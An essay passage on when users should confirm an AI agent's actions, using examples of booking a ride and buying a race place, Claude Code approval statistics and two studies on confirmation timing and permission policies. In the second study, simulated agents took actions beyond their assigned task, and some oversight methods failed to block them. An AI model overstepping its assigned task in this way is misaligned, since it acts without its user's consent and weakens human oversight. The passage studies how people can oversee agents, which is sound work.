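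Claude Code users approve 97% of permission requests but reject 39% of the plans it presents. Most of the requests were probably for safe commands, so the high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless. But plans appear less often and concern things users have opinions about. "Order this ride to Park Road for £18?" is more like a plan than like yet another technical command, so the runner may well read it. She would be less likely to read it if Gemini also asked before opening the app, choosing a pick-up point and selecting a car.

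For longer jobs, asking the user to confirm only at the end may be too late. *When Should Users Check?* (2025) compared confirmation during a task and at the end, with 48 people from a university community. According to Salerno and colleagues, participants preferred to confirm intermediate steps, because an early mistake can spread and force the agent to start again. For a three-minute ride, a single question before payment is probably enough.

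Standing orders are harder, because the user may be asleep when the agent needs an answer. She could set rules in advance, but *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) gives some reason to doubt that this would protect her well. In the study, 113 participants supervised a simulated day of 18 agent actions, seven of which went beyond the assigned task. Salerno and colleagues report that rules participants wrote themselves blocked less of this overreach than asking them to approve or reject each action, or having a model review the actions. Most of the unwanted actions went ahead because a person had explicitly approved them.

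The runner could tell the race agent to ask before it pays, which would protect her from entering the wrong race. But if the place came up at three in the morning, someone else might buy it before she woke.
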